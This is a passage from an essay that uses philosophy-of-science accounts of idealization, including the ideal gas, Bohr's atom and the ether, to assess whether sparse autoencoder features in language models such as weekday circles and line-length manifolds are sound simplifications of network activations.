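where R is now the Rydberg constant. A jump from 3 to 2 gives 656 nanometres, hydrogen's red line. Bohr could calculate R from the mass and charge of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's constant. According to Luo and Chua, his value agreed with measurements to three figures, which was a major reason why physicists took up the model.

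The first corrections to Bohr's model worked as well as those for gases had. Bohr let the nucleus move slightly, which changed the predicted ratio between certain frequencies of ionized helium and hydrogen from 4 to 4.0016, in agreement with experiment. In 1916, Sommerfeld added the effects of relativity and predicted the fine structure of hydrogen, in which some spectral lines are actually several lines close together. His version reduces to Bohr's when the electron moves much slower than light.

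The orbits also look more realistic as they get larger. In classical physics, a circling electron emits light at the frequency at which it circles. The light from a jump from orbit 2 to orbit 1 has three times the frequency of the orbit the electron leaves, but for a jump from orbit 100 to orbit 99 the two frequencies differ by only 1.5 per cent.

But nobody could make the model work for ordinary helium, which has just two electrons. Luo and Chua, following the historian Helge Kragh, say that persistent discrepancies like this were a major reason physicists abandoned the model, even before Erwin Schrödinger published his theory in 1926. Schrödinger's hydrogen atom has the same basic energy levels as Bohr's but no orbits. In its lowest state, the electron has zero orbital angular momentum, whereas Bohr had given it one unit.

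Sommerfeld's formula for the fine structure gives the same energies as later quantum theory, but part of the effect comes from the electron's spin, which his model didn't contain. A correction can thus improve a model's predictions even when the picture behind them is wrong. Luo and Chua discuss the philosopher Alisa Bokulich's view that Bohr's model, though a fiction, still offers a genuine explanation of the hydrogen atom. They also note that physicists still use Sommerfeld's extended version as a first approximation for hydrogen.

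### The static universe and the ether

In 1917, Albert Einstein published a model of the universe as a whole. Weatherall (2025), in *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, traces it to three assumptions: space is finite, matter fills it evenly, and nothing changes over time. Einstein's original equations had no such solution, so he added a term, the cosmological constant Λ, whose repulsion could balance gravity. In this model, the distance between two far-apart pieces of matter obeys

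acceleration / distance = (Λ − 4πGρ)/3

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ is now the density of matter, and Λ is in matching units. The universe stands still if Λ is exactly 4πGρ. Suppose that all distances grow by 1 per cent. The density then falls by about 3 per cent while Λ stays the same, so the right-hand side becomes positive and the expansion speeds up. If distances shrink slightly, the universe collapses. The model could therefore not have described even a universe that was almost static for long, and within about a decade astronomers found that distant galaxies are moving away.

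Cosmologists gave up the assumption that the universe doesn't change over time, but kept the assumption that matter is spread evenly, even though it is obviously clumped into stars and galaxies. Weatherall defends the assumption of even spread as an ordinary idealization. On very large scales matter is spread nearly evenly, and cosmologists can add small irregularities to calculate how galaxies began to form. Cosmologists brought back the cosmological constant in 1998, when two groups found that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

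Luo and Chua count the static universe as a failed idealization. By Weisberg's definition it was a mistake rather than an idealization, since Einstein thought the universe really was static. Weatherall adds that Einstein's reasons were mostly matters of principle, with only weak support from observation.

The ether was a mistake of a more drastic kind. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light is a wave and assumed that it needs a medium, as sound needs air. The medium had to be stiff enough to carry vibrations at 300,000 kilometres per second and yet let the planets pass through it without slowing down. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along paths of about 11 metres at right angles to each other, and compared them as they turned the apparatus. The Earth moves around the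 Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so they expected the light waves to shift by

2 × 11 m / (5.5 × 10⁻⁷ m) × (10⁻⁴)² = 0.4 wavelengths

The shift they found was less than a twentieth of this. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald kept the ether by supposing that objects contract along their direction of motion, just enough to hide the effect. In 1905, Einstein's theory of relativity predicted the same contraction without an ether, and most physicists eventually stopped assuming one.

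### Wrong about something, or about nothing

The ideal gas law is based on a false assumption about real molecules, that they don't interact. When van der Waals dropped that assumption, he could ask how strongly the molecules attract each other. Nobody could refine the value of the ether's stiffness in the same way, because the ether doesn't exist.

We can't tell from successful predictions which kind of error we are dealing with. In the 1820s, Augustin-Jean Fresnel used a mechanical ether to derive equations for how much light a surface such as glass reflects. The equations are correct, and opticians still use them, because Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism leads to the same equations without relying on the ether's mechanics.

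The distinction also applies to the parts of a model. Bohr was right that there are electrons, nuclei and separate energy levels, but wrong that electrons move in orbits. The independent-electron model is an intermediate case, because it describes something that exists but is not quite what its inventors had in mind.

### Four tests

We can compare the cases by asking whether physicists know where each idealization works, whether its error shrinks in a limit they can state, whether corrections extend it without replacing its parts, and whether a deeper theory explains its success.

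| Idealization | Where it works | Limit in which the error shrinks | Do corrections keep its parts? | Deeper theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas | Thin gases, far from condensing | Density goes to zero | Yes, the molecules gain size and forces | Statistical mechanics |
| Frictionless fluid | Outside the boundary layer and wake | Viscosity goes to zero, but not for the drag on a round pole | Yes, with a boundary layer added | The equations of viscous flow |
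| Independent electrons | Most cold metals that are not superconducting | Energy above the Fermi level goes to zero | Partly, with quasiparticles in place of electrons | Landau's theory |
| Bohr's orbits | Energy levels of atoms with one electron | Orbits become very large | No, the orbits go | Quantum mechanics, without orbits |
| Static universe | Only over times too short for expansion to matter | None, because small departures grow | Partly, the even spread of matter stays | General relativity, which shows it to be unstable |
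| Ether | Nowhere, as a material | None | No | Relativity and electromagnetism, without an ether |

Bohr's model does well on most of these tests, but physics still gave up its orbits. The case against them is that quantum mechanics explains the energy levels without orbits. Statistical mechanics, by contrast, explains the ideal gas law using the same molecules that the ideal gas model assumes. An explanation of why a model works can therefore support the model's parts or make them unnecessary.

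As with the inclined plane, the range of validity depends on the question. Sullivan contrasts the ideal gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This simplification was later dropped because it distorted the comparison between roads and farms, putting too much of the blame on farms. It might have done little harm in an estimate of the country's total emissions.

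Philosophers disagree about whether an idealization needs a deeper theory to justify relying on it. McMullin distrusted quantum field theory's early methods for removing infinite results because they had no theoretical justification, even though they predicted well. Luo and Chua reply that repeated agreement with measurements is enough to justify a model if refinements keep shrinking the discrepancies in new experiments. Freeman Dyson defended the quantum field theory methods in 1949 by pointing to their success in applications, and a theoretical explanation came only in the 1970s. Bohr's model of the atom supports Luo and Chua's insistence on new experiments, because it kept improving when tested on hydrogen, and physicists found its flaws only when they applied it to helium.

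A neural network may represent that a text is in French, but with a direction that varies with the context or a strength that doesn't simply add to the rest. Researchers could then correct the description and keep the feature, as physicists did with the ideal gas. Or a latent labelled "French" may, like the ether, correspond to nothing that the network represents, even if it helps to reconstruct the activations. A less drastic possibility, closer to the quasiparticle, is that the latent does pick out something in the network but the label is wrong about what it is.

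## How far do activations depart from the linear sparse picture, and can the departures be corrected?

If linear features are a Galilean idealization, researchers should be able to correct the description while keeping the features, as van der Waals kept the molecules but gave them a size. Real activations depart from the linear sparse picture in two ways. Some of what a network represents has a shape that doesn't fit on one line, and every SAE leaves out part of the activation, for reasons that may be unrelated to shape.

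### Days of the week

The best-known departure is a circular feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any two ordinary features can be grouped and called two-dimensional, so they excluded features that are reducible. By their definition, a feature is reducible if we can rotate the axes so that it splits into statistically independent parts, like the latitude and longitude of a place, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle doesn't split, because however we rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves at most two possible values for the other.

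To find such features, they sorted the directions of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. Three clusters contained the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These three clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a score for how hard a cluster is to split. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

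Engels and colleagues then gave models 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although it has the circles too. In the two models that could do the task, the researchers moved the activation at the day's name to another day's point on the circle and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

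However, the points between the days on the circle may mean nothing. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they did this at an early layer, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Earlier work had found a smooth change, but only by moving activations at a late layer, where they feed almost directly into the output.

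Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days might represent time of day or uncertainty. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases like "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, along the spoke for one of the days, rather than around the circle towards the other.

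These results fit the linear picture better than the original discovery did. Time of day has its own direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the circle. Uncertainty mostly changes the strength of one day's direction. The effect of context also looks additive. Gupta and colleagues took web page excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven points together, and subtracting this common shift cut the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius.

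If the network uses only seven points, seven latents can describe them, though a list of latents leaves out the order of the days. But weekdays favour this reading because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues haven't yet tested a continuous concept such as colour. They also caution that the model's scores for the day names cause much of the step-like pattern, and that researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others.

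The experiments by Engels and colleagues show that later layers use the circle to tell which day it is, but not that they compute the sum by rotating around it. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues for the finding that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle in the calculation. That paper's title states that Llama uses base-10 addition instead.

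### Line lengths on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a curve that does seem to take part in a calculation. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional version of one.) They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the line contains so far, although it receives tokens of different lengths. Its activations represent this count along a curve that twists through several dimensions. Attention heads, the components that combine information from different token positions, compare the count with the line width. They rotate the curve for one relative to the curve for the other, so that the two match best when the line is nearly full.

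A curve is useful because it can separate neighbouring values more than a straight line can when vector length is limited. Suppose a network has to represent the counts from 1 to 150 with vectors no longer than 1. If it spaces them evenly along a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are about 0.013 apart, and the network can tell 80 from 81 only by this small difference in strength. Around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring counts are about 0.042 apart, and a curve that winds through more dimensions can separate them further.

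Dictionary latents do respond to the count. Each is active over a range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap, much as "place cells" in a rat's brain are active in overlapping parts of a room. Gurnee and colleagues could describe the mechanism with these latents, but only by breaking one rotation into many small interactions. They could describe it more simply using the curve.

### Onions

A network can also store several features along the same direction and distinguish them by magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence one item at a time and then repeat it. The smallest networks stored each position at its own order of magnitude. The researchers called these layered representations onions.

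A simplified version with two symbols, A and B, shows how this works. Give the symbols directions at right angles, and multiply the first item by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes

1·A + 0.1·B + 0.01·A = 1.01·A + 0.1·B

To read the sequence back, we take the largest component, A, and subtract 1 from it. The largest remaining component is B at 0.1, and subtracting that leaves only A at 0.01. No direction represents "A in third place", so no dot product with a fixed probe can detect it reliably.

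An SAE with one direction for A and one for B would reconstruct this vector perfectly from two active latents. Someone who looked at their strengths would conclude that A is strongly present and B weakly present, and would miss both the order and the second A. So zero reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that we can learn what the network has stored by looking at the latents.

Csordás and colleagues presented the onions as a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which a single counterexample is enough to refute. For the Galilean reading, it matters more that the larger networks in the same study used linear representations. The departure may be confined to networks with too little capacity, just as departures from the ideal gas law are largest in dense gases. This is only a guess, because the study covered one simple task and didn't include large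 language models.

### How much do SAEs leave out?

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., Anthropic, 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Because variance is a squared quantity, if 35 per cent of it is missing, the size of the error is typically about 59 per cent of the activation's distance from the mean.

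Larger dictionaries leave out less. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes, including one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. For a fixed number of active latents, the error fell roughly as

error = A·n^(−β) + E

where n is the number of latents, and A, β and E are constants that they fitted to the results. The first term shrinks steadily as the dictionary grows. E is a floor that no dictionary size would get below if the formula continued to hold, though allowing more active latents lowers it. Some of the floor may be close to random noise, which no sparse dictionary can compress.

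Gao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model then predicted text. With the largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This comparison is useful because the raw change in prediction error is hard to interpret by itself.

SAE reconstruction errors aren't random. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that about half of the error vector, and over 90 per cent of its length, could be predicted linearly from the activation. They also found that larger SAEs had high errors on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

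An error that a linear map can predict may come from features missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary lacks a direction d at right angles to all the others, the error is the activation's component along d, which a linear map can compute exactly. But if an SAE has no missing features and makes every strength 10 per cent too low, its error is a tenth of the activation, which is just as predictable. Attributing all of the predictable half to undiscovered features therefore requires further evidence. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that the unpredictable half contains fewer unlearned features, so a bigger dictionary may not remove it. They also found that this half causes a proportionate share of the damage to the model's predictions.

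### Covering a circle with directions

Curved features could explain both why the error falls so steadily and why part of it is hard to predict. Suppose a network represents a feature on a circle of radius 1 and uses every point on it. An SAE has n directions spaced evenly around the circle, with one latent active at a time. The error is largest for a point halfway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of π/n from each. The best reconstruction is the point's projection onto either direction, which leaves an error of length sin(π/n).

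| Directions | Worst error, one latent active | Share of squared length | Total strength at the same point, two latents active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 75 per cent | 2 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 6.7 per cent | 1.035 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.1 per cent | 1.0005 |

With 100 directions, the error is small enough for most purposes, but nothing in the dictionary represents the circle. The dictionary has 100 separate latents, and a researcher who reads their descriptions one by one would have to work out that they belong together and in what order. Enlarging the dictionary from 12 directions to 100 reduces the error, but the assumption that each feature has one dimension is still false.

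The last column shows why training may favour this outcome. If two latents can be active at once, three directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, because each point lies between two neighbouring directions. But the L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the active latents. Halfway between two of the three directions, that total is 2, compared with 1.035 for 12 directions and almost exactly 1 for 100. An SAE can therefore lower its penalty by adding directions to a plane that three already cover.

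In the one-latent case, a linear map predicts very little of the error. With 12 directions and points spread evenly around the circle, the best linear prediction captures only 2.3 per cent of the squared error, because the error changes sign at each direction and at each midpoint between neighbouring directions. Tiled curves would therefore contribute mainly to the half of the dark matter that a linear map cannot predict, although other faults of an SAE could contribute to it too.

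When many directions already approximate a circle, halving the error takes about twice as many. On a surface it takes about four times as many, and on a shape with D dimensions about 2 to the power of D times as many. A steady fall in error as dictionaries grow could therefore come from capturing new features or from dividing a few curved ones into smaller pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled this competition in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In one regime, an SAE uses so many latents on curved features that it learns far fewer features than it has latents. They couldn't settle whether real SAEs are in that regime.

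In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish tiling from what they call capture. An SAE captures a curved feature if the same few latents are active all along it and their directions span the flat region that contains it. On artificial data, capture was best with about four active latents and got worse with more or fewer. In practice, SAEs mixed the two solutions, with many redundant latents active at each point.

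Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture follows if the reconstruction is good, k of the dictionary's directions span the k-dimensional region, and no two directions in the dictionary overlap too much. For a plane, the limit on their dot product is 1/3. Neighbours among the 12 directions above have a dot product of 0.87, so the proof doesn't apply to a dictionary that has already tiled the circle. The proof also assumes an ideal method of finding the strengths, which an SAE's one-step encoder only approximates.

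### Dictionaries of planes and curves

A real correction would drop the assumption that each feature has one dimension. Engels and colleagues propose replacing the sum of directions with

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + error

where each V is a set of directions that spans a line, a plane or a larger flat region, and each f is a list of coordinates within that region. If every region is a line, we get the original picture back. Bhalla and colleagues go one step further and let each term be a point on a curved shape. Both versions keep additivity and sparsity.

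A plane with two coordinates describes the circle exactly, but it also allows points inside and outside the circle that the network may never use. A circular unit would need only an angle, so it would be more informative. But if there is no limit on the size of units, a single unit with as many dimensions as the activation could reproduce everything, and we would learn nothing from it. Researchers who allow larger units therefore have to penalize the number of dimensions as well as the number of active units, or the correction becomes ad hoc.

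So far, researchers have mostly looked for such units by grouping the latents of ordinary SAEs. Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose directions are similar. Bhalla and colleagues argue that similar directions aren't always enough, and grouped latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. On artificial data, their method recovered the original shapes without being given them. They warn that grouping is unreliable when a latent responds to several unrelated things, but consider it the best option until someone designs a better dictionary.

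In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained autoencoders whose latents are quadratic rather than linear functions of the activation. A quadratic function such as x² + y² is constant on any circle around the origin, whereas a dot product with a fixed direction varies around the circle. They describe the work as an initial step.

### What would a successful correction prove?

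By McMullin's argument, the success of such corrections would support realism about features, the view that they are part of the network's real structure. Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, illustrates the argument with a pendulum. A physicist who takes the simple model's account of the forces seriously can see how to add a term for air resistance. If the model merely happened to fit the data, there would be no reason to expect the extra term to work.

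The weekday circle is another small example, in which a correction built from SAE latents worked at a layer it had not been fitted to. Engels and colleagues found a plane by grouping SAE latents at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, then used it to change the day at other layers. For comparison, they fitted a circle directly to layer 8 activations from the weekday questions. The directly fitted circle worked slightly better at layer 8 but had almost no effect at layer 6, where the SAE's plane still gave the new day's answer an average lead of 2.32 in the model's scores.

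Saatsi thinks realists must also explain what the model gets right and why its false parts don't matter to its success. He suggests checking whether the model would still have succeeded if its false assumptions had been different. Researchers can run this check directly on an SAE, because its size and penalty are easy to vary. The plane of the weekday circle should stay the same across these variations if it belongs to the network, but the number of latents that tile the circle will probably change.

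Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that scientists can rarely undo an idealization by putting back what they left out. Their examples come from economics. In the 1920s, Frank Knight imagined an "economic man" with perfect knowledge and foresight. Knight later remarked that a man who knows everything has no need to reason, and so is no more intelligent than a slot machine. To make him realistic, an economist would have to give him a mind, which the original model never contained, as well as some ignorance. Knuuttila and Morgan also point out that many neglected factors, each too small to matter alone, can matter together.

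Their objection applies well to SAEs. Van der Waals could add two constants and leave the rest of the gas law alone. If we replace one direction in a dictionary with a plane, the feature's strength is no longer a single number, the rule against negative strengths stops making sense, and the penalty has to treat two coordinates as one unit. We then have to retrain the dictionary, which can move every other direction. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues more generally that we usually can't divide a model into accurate parts responsible for its success and inaccurate parts that do no harm. Training adjusts all the directions in a dictionary together, so a false assumption about one feature can distort its neighbours.

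Luo and Chua accept much of this but think the critics ask for too much by requiring a return to a complete description of the real system, which physicists never have. For Luo and Chua, it is enough to show that the model is close to a more realistic description in the respects that matter for its purpose, even if that description is also idealized. Interpretability researchers do have a complete description, in the weights and activations, but without a list of true features they can't use it to determine whether a plane is more realistic than 12 directions.

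### Three ways to check

Luo and Chua's strictest check, which they call intra-model, compares the idealized model with more realistic members of the same family. We vary a parameter and show that the difference vanishes in some limit, as it does for the ideal gas when the density falls. The length of the arc that a network uses is a better parameter here than the number of latents, since a dictionary with more latents isn't more realistic. If a feature's values lie within an angle α on either side of a direction, that direction alone reconstructs them with an error of at most sin α times their length. This bound is 9 per cent when α is 5 degrees, and it goes to zero as the arc shrinks. One-dimensional features are therefore a controlled idealization of gently curved ones. To use this result, researchers would have to measure the arcs feature by feature, which they have done for only a few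 concepts, such as weekdays, whose arc is a full circle.

When no such parameter is available, researchers can use an inter-model check, which tests whether the same phenomenon appears in models built on different assumptions. Luo and Chua's example is the singularity inside a black hole. It first appeared in solutions of Einstein's equations that assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that it was a product of that assumption. Later theorems that don't assume symmetry showed that singularities form under much more general conditions.

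The weekday circle has passed a check of this kind, though most latents have received far less scrutiny. The circle appears in clusters of SAE latents, in a statistical analysis of activations that uses no SAE, and in several models. Each method finds the same order of days, although researchers disagree about what lies between the days on the circle.

An inter-model check can also draw on a model from another field. For example, physicists argue that gravitational waves carry energy because they resemble electromagnetic waves, which certainly do. Luo and Chua insist that the resemblance must be physical as well as mathematical. The comparison between latents and place cells is weaker in this respect. We would expect any sparse method that has to cover a curve to produce overlapping ranges of activity, so the overlap may reflect the dictionary more than the network.

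Bohr's model failed the third check, measurement, when physicists applied it to helium. At each stage, the remaining differences from experiment should help scientists decide what to change next. A model that eventually passes can match experiment poorly at first. In the 1960s, a simple model of magnetism called the Ising model gave 5.2 for a quantity that describes how a gas behaves near its critical point. Experiments suggested about 4.2, and the older theories gave 3. Physicists came to rely on the Ising model because later calculations and experiments brought the figures closer together.

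The fall in reconstruction error over the course of SAE research is a weak version of this check, for the reason the circle illustrates. The study of dark matter is closer to what Luo and Chua have in mind because it looks for a pattern in what the model leaves out. In the eighteenth century, Newton's theory seemed to account for only half of the slow rotation of the Moon's orbit, until Alexis Clairaut took the calculation one step further and derived the rest from the same law of gravity.

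Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tried two ways to reduce the part of the SAE error that a linear map can't predict. A better method of choosing feature strengths reduced it only very slightly, so the encoder's quick estimate of those strengths is probably not the main cause. Predicting the activation partly from SAE outputs at earlier layers reduced it more, but doesn't show what the missing part represents. If curved features are responsible, a dictionary of planes or curves should reduce this error on the same text that ordinary SAEs reconstruct badly, without using more active coordinates.

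## Do linear features capture what makes a difference to the network's behaviour?

On the minimalist reading, a dictionary's mistakes don't need correcting if they make no difference to the behaviour we want to explain. Philosophers disagree about how to show that something makes no difference, and a dictionary would have to meet different requirements under each account.

### Taking out one factor at a time

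Michael Strevens starts with a true causal model of an event, detailed enough that the event follows from it logically. He then removes one factor at a time, and puts it back only if the event no longer follows from the rest of the model. The factors that remain are the difference-makers. We can also make a statement vaguer instead of removing it. To explain why a window broke, we can replace the brick's exact mass of 2.13 kilograms with "at least half a kilogram", provided that any such brick thrown at that speed would have broken it.

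According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the goal of Strevens's procedure is to find the version of a model that best combines generality, cohesion and accuracy, which he calls an explanatory kernel. Without the cohesion requirement, we could make an explanation more general by adding alternatives. "Someone threw a brick or a gas main exploded" covers more broken windows than "someone threw a brick", but it's a worse explanation of a window that was broken by a brick.

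Idealization comes last in Strevens's account. According to Boyle's law, the pressure of a thin gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. An explanation of the law can leave out collisions between molecules because they make no difference to it. A physicist who says that the molecules never collide adds a falsehood, but Strevens thinks this is a useful way to tell the reader that collisions are irrelevant.

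Whether a factor makes a difference depends on how we describe the outcome. Slight friction on a slope may make no difference to whether a block reaches the bottom within a second, but still change its time measured to the nearest hundredth of a second.

A neural network's weights and activation give us a complete causal model. If we write the activation as the reconstruction plus the error, the error makes no difference as long as the output follows from the reconstruction alone. Researchers usually test this by setting the error to zero and running the later layers. But when Strevens removes a factor from a model, he leaves its value unspecified rather than setting it to zero, so the outcome must follow from the rest of the model whatever value the factor takes.

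Suppose the top token leads by 0.5 when the error is zero, and this SAE's errors can shift the lead by up to 0.8 in either direction. Deleting the error doesn't change the top token, but a different error could have put another token first. The explanation therefore has to include at least the vague statement that the error didn't reduce the lead by more than 0.5. A stricter test would replace the error with errors from other texts and check that the output stays the same.

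### Proving that the details are irrelevant

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, deny that sharing features with a real system is what makes a model explanatory. One of their examples is a model of fluid flow, which Rice (2018) describes in detail in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. In this model, point particles move on a grid of hexagons, and each can move in only six directions. When particles meet and their momenta add to zero, they turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid is anything like this, yet with enough particles the model reproduces many of the large-scale patterns of real flow.

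On this account, the explanation comes from showing that the grid and the real fluids belong to what physicists call a universality class, a large class of systems that all flow in the same way because the details that distinguish them are irrelevant. A simpler case, which Rice also uses, is the central limit theorem. If we roll 100 fair dice, the total averages 350 and exceeds 380 about 4 per cent of the time. Now replace each die with a coin that has 1.79 on one side and 5.21 on the other, which gives it the same average and spread as the die. The total of 100 coins also exceeds 380 about 4 per cent of the time. The coin is a poor likeness of a die, but by the theorem, the total of many independent throws depends almost entirely on the average and spread of each throw.

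If we applied this account to a dictionary, its latents wouldn't have to correspond to anything in the network. We would instead have to prove that the later layers produce the same behaviour for a whole class of activations, including both the real activation and its reconstruction, and identify what puts an activation in that class. Vompa's bound on reading features is a small step towards such a proof, since it holds for almost any random choice of directions, so the exact directions don't matter. But it covers only a single reading step with random directions, and researchers have nothing comparable for the later layers of a trained language model. Swapping in many different errors could show that a behaviour doesn't depend on the error, but it wouldn't explain why.

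The account is also controversial in physics. Physicists identify universality classes by renormalization, which repeatedly averages out small-scale detail. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that renormalization can't, at least by itself, answer the questions that Batterman and Rice think a minimal model has to answer. Strevens's test is therefore more practical for SAEs. Researchers can apply it to one behaviour of one network at a time, without a general theory.

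### Explanation or rationalization?

Philosophers first applied these ideas to AI in a debate about simpler methods for explaining an AI system's decisions. One such method, LIME, makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum of input features to the results. The weights indicate which features mattered most, such as an applicant's debts in a loan decision. SHAP, a related method, assigns credit to features using a formula from game theory.

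Critics object that such methods only offer rationalizations. The weighted sum works quite differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers, so they conclude that it can't help us understand the network much. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and sometimes gives wrong answers, but we still learn something about gases from it.

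Fleisher distinguishes idealizations from plain mistakes by looking for three benefits. The first is simplification, as in LIME's weighted sum, which a person could work through with pen and paper. The second is flagging, which Strevens describes, where an obviously false value such as zero marks a factor as irrelevant. The third is focus, which means bringing out one pattern by ignoring factors that do make a difference. For example, vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that haven't, and biologists explain how this evolved using a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Real bats differ from the model in ways that affect their evolution, but including those differences would make it harder to see why sharing is beneficial in the long run.

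Fleisher treats these benefits as evidence of idealization but not as proof of it. He points out that simple, false models are easy to invent, and that a model must also predict well. He admits that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter, so well-supported uses of them may be rare for now.

An SAE simplifies differently from LIME, by using only a few of its many latents to describe each activation. It is harder to claim that an SAE also flags what makes no difference to the network's behaviour. A diagram that omits the reconstruction error treats it as zero, but the omission is a useful signal only if someone has already checked that the error is irrelevant.

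A researcher could appeal to focus to defend an SAE even if its error affects the output. They could say that the dictionary highlights one pattern, such as that a strong French latent tends to produce French answers, and that other influences sometimes override it. That may be a reasonable defence, but it gives up the minimalist claim that whatever the dictionary leaves out makes no difference.

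### Three rules for testing an explanation

Sullivan thinks Fleisher shows that LIME and SHAP aim at minimalist idealization but doesn't test whether they achieve it. She proposes three rules for such a test, based on Strevens's account. The rules don't cover SAEs, so the last column of the table adapts them.

| Rule | For LIME or SHAP | For a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The simple model gives the same output as the network for every input | The network gives the same output for every input when the reconstruction takes the place of the activation |
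| Elimination | The network's decision stays the same when we remove any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant | The behaviour stays the same when we delete the error, or any of the active latents that the explanation leaves out |
| Probability | Either rule holds with a probability above some threshold | The same |

The best feature-importance method in a 2019 comparison matched the network about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. Both methods therefore fail the map rule. Sullivan also doubts that 80 per cent agreement would show that an explanation identifies the causes of a decision, though it might be enough for finding bugs or bias.

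Map is a weak rule on its own, because two systems can give the same outputs for different reasons. Páez notes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that simple stand-ins for a network approximate its outputs but contain no information about the algorithm that produces them. Researchers have also built classifiers designed to make LIME and SHAP miss the feature that matters most. Such a classifier can come close to satisfying map while clearly violating elimination, so Sullivan suggests that an explanation may have to satisfy both.

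Map is even weaker for a dictionary at a single layer. LIME's weighted sum replaces the whole network, but an SAE's reconstruction replaces only one activation, and the original network still computes everything before and after it. If the output stays the same, we know the reconstruction preserved what the later layers needed, but not how they used it.

Deleting the error from an activation leaves the reconstruction, so it is the same operation as substituting the reconstruction for the activation. The two rules still differ in that map covers all inputs, whereas elimination can hold for one decision and fail for another. Elimination also applies to latents that the explanation omits. If 100 latents are active at the word "tribunal" and the explanation mentions only the two for French and legal language, removing the other 98 along with the error should preserve the model's behaviour.

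Elimination also applies to every combination of the omitted factors. A network with an SAE at each of 12 layers has 12 errors at each token position, and there are 4,095 ways to delete one or more of them. Deleting them all at once isn't enough, because their effects can cancel. If the error at layer 5 raises a token's score by 0.6 and the error at layer 9 lowers it by 0.6, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, even though deleting either one alone would change it. Two factors can also be redundant. If both the error and a latent indicate that the text is in French, we may be able to delete either without changing the network's answer, but not both.

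The probability rule requires a threshold suited to the behaviour. Suppose a network running on reconstructed activations picks the same next token as the original 95 per cent of the time, and that the mismatches are independent. The chance that it produces the same 100-token answer is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Many of the answers that differ could still be in the right language and reach the right conclusion.

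Even if a feature passed all three tests, we would learn only about the network. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a more detailed account of a network's internal circuits is more informative about the network, but doesn't by itself show that the world works the same way. For example, a latent for high debt could make a difference to the output of a bank's model even if debt doesn't make borrowers default.

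### What happens when researchers delete the error

Sullivan knew of no experiment on LIME or SHAP that captured the elimination rule. For SAEs, such experiments are easy to run.

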